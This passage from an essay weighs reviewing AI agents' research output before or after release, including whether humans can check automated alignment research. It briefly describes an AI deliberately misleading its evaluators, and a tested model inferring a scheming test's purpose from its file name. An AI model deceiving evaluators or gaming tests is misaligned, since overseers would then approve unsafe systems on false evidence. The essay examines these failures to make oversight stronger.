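Neither measure includes defects that nobody has noticed. A group could estimate how many there are by re-examining a random sample of merged artifacts a few months later. For example, if a careful review of 200 artifacts finds ten defects and the group had already reverted two of them, then reverts account for a fifth of the defects found.

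### Why a finding is harder to revert than code

A wrong finding like the one in the overnight report rarely causes a visible failure, so the daily chance that somebody discovers it may be far below 9%, the threshold at which the average in the earlier table becomes infinite.

Reverting a file doesn't change what its readers believe. If 30 people read the report before the group withdraws it, and the correction reaches 80% of them, the other six will go on planning experiments around a false result. Staging the release, for instance by showing the finding to three specialists a week before everyone else, would reduce that number. It would make the mistake easier to notice only if those specialists checked the work, and the group would then be holding the finding for review before releasing it, as it does when it holds first.

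To merge findings first with reasonable safety, a group would have to build its own system for detecting errors and warning the people affected. It could rerun important results every month with an independently written script, and automatically notify everyone whose work lists a withdrawn finding as an input. For formal proofs, part of this is already automatic. If a maintainer removes a theorem from a Lean library, every proof that uses it stops compiling, so nobody has to search for the dependent work.

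A finding can also influence how a group trains its next model, and withdrawing the finding later would not retrain that model. After reading that rewording makes no difference, the exam group might leave reworded questions out of the training data, and the new model would handle them worse. If that model also runs the group's agents, it may write the next report on the subject.

### Can people check alignment research well enough?

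Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers disagree about whether people can check this work well enough to let agents do most of it. This is a disagreement about the catch rate in the break-even rule, and in alignment research late removal may be impossible.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks there is "a real shot" at doing it safely. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

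- **Improving a number**, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. This is the easiest to evaluate.
- **Normal science**, where experiments, predictions and mathematics constrain the answer. People have a good record of judging such work.
- **Conceptual research**, where people can do little more than think the argument through. Their record here is much weaker.

Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in the first two groups. He would have agents do much of that work first, partly to develop better ways of checking the third group. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* similarly argues that many alignment tasks are plausibly ordinary engineering, such as debugging large programs and obtaining good training data.

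People can evaluate how an AI works as well as what it produces. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. They train an AI on the first level and test it on the second, which gives some evidence about how well it will do on the third. He warns that this fails if the AI is deliberately misleading its evaluators.

He also briefly describes an arrangement close to merging first, in which automated research continues while people evaluate the results and step in only if they find a problem. But he notes that developers can try again if a mistake ruins a training run, while they might not get another chance if it undermines a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Under the break-even rule, a group could therefore merge some experiments before vetting them and still hold every safety case.

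#### Errors that reviewers don't see

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI are less optimistic, even assuming no agent tries to deceive anyone. They argue that alignment research depends on judgements that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong, such as how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a far more capable one. Training agents on human approval makes their work look right to people, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

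Agents may also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might use the file name "scheming_test.py" for a test of whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and the model could work out from the name what the test is for.

Combining results creates a further problem. Suppose five experiments each have a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03%. If all five depend on one flawed method, it can be as high as 20%. Reviewers could correctly approve each experiment and still have far too much confidence in the five together. The overall safety assessment therefore has to pass the gate separately, and its reviewers need to know which experiments share methods, data or agents.

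In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Science has in this sense merged first and reverted later. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Under the plan they examine, each model also helps produce the evidence that its successor is safe, so the danger can carry over from one generation to the next.

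A commenter on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks alignment research will always differ from research that makes AI more capable, because it depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, while capabilities research ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue.

Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. think that conceptual work is hard to evaluate, and both look to better oversight methods and to what AIs learn from easier tasks. They disagree about how likely success on checkable research is to carry over to research that is hard to check. Until someone shows that it does, the cautious view is more convincing for safety assessments, where one escape could do irreversible harm.

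Holding an artifact at a merge gate doesn't make its reviewers better at spotting mistakes. If they catch almost none, approval after a long wait is no better evidence that the work is sound than approval on the first day. The group can then keep the work in the staging area until somebody finds a way to check it, or merge it and knowingly accept the risk.

### Comparing three policies

Most groups produce several kinds of artifacts, and the break-even rule gives a different result for each. In this invented example, agents submit 200 artifacts a week, review catches 80% of defects, and each delay takes one hour.

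| Kind of artifact | Number per week | Defective | Extra cost of late removal | Saved by holding, per artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as documentation | 140 | 2% | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Ordinary, such as a single analysis | 50 | 5% | 40 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Foundational, such as a scoring script | 10 | 10% | 400 hours | 32 hours |

The group could hold everything, hold only the ordinary and foundational artifacts, or merge everything first. The weekly costs would be:

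| Policy | Delay | Late removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 200 hours | 101 hours | 301 hours |
| Hold by risk | 60 hours | 106 hours | 166 hours |
| Merge first | 0 hours | 506 hours | 506 hours |

Holding by risk is better because it avoids 140 delays and adds only about five hours of late removal. The reviewers can handle 120 artifacts a week, so they would fall behind if the group held all 200 but would have time to spare if it held 60.

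The order would change if agents cut the time needed for late removal to a tenth for every kind of artifact. Merging first would then take 51 hours, less than either of the other policies in the table, but holding only the ten foundational artifacts would take 29. So even a group that is very good at undoing mistakes should probably hold the few artifacts that most of its other work depends on.

Holding by risk works only if the group classifies artifacts correctly. Each foundational artifact that the group merges as routine adds about 31 hours to the total. If the group misclassified five of the ten, holding everything would take less time overall.
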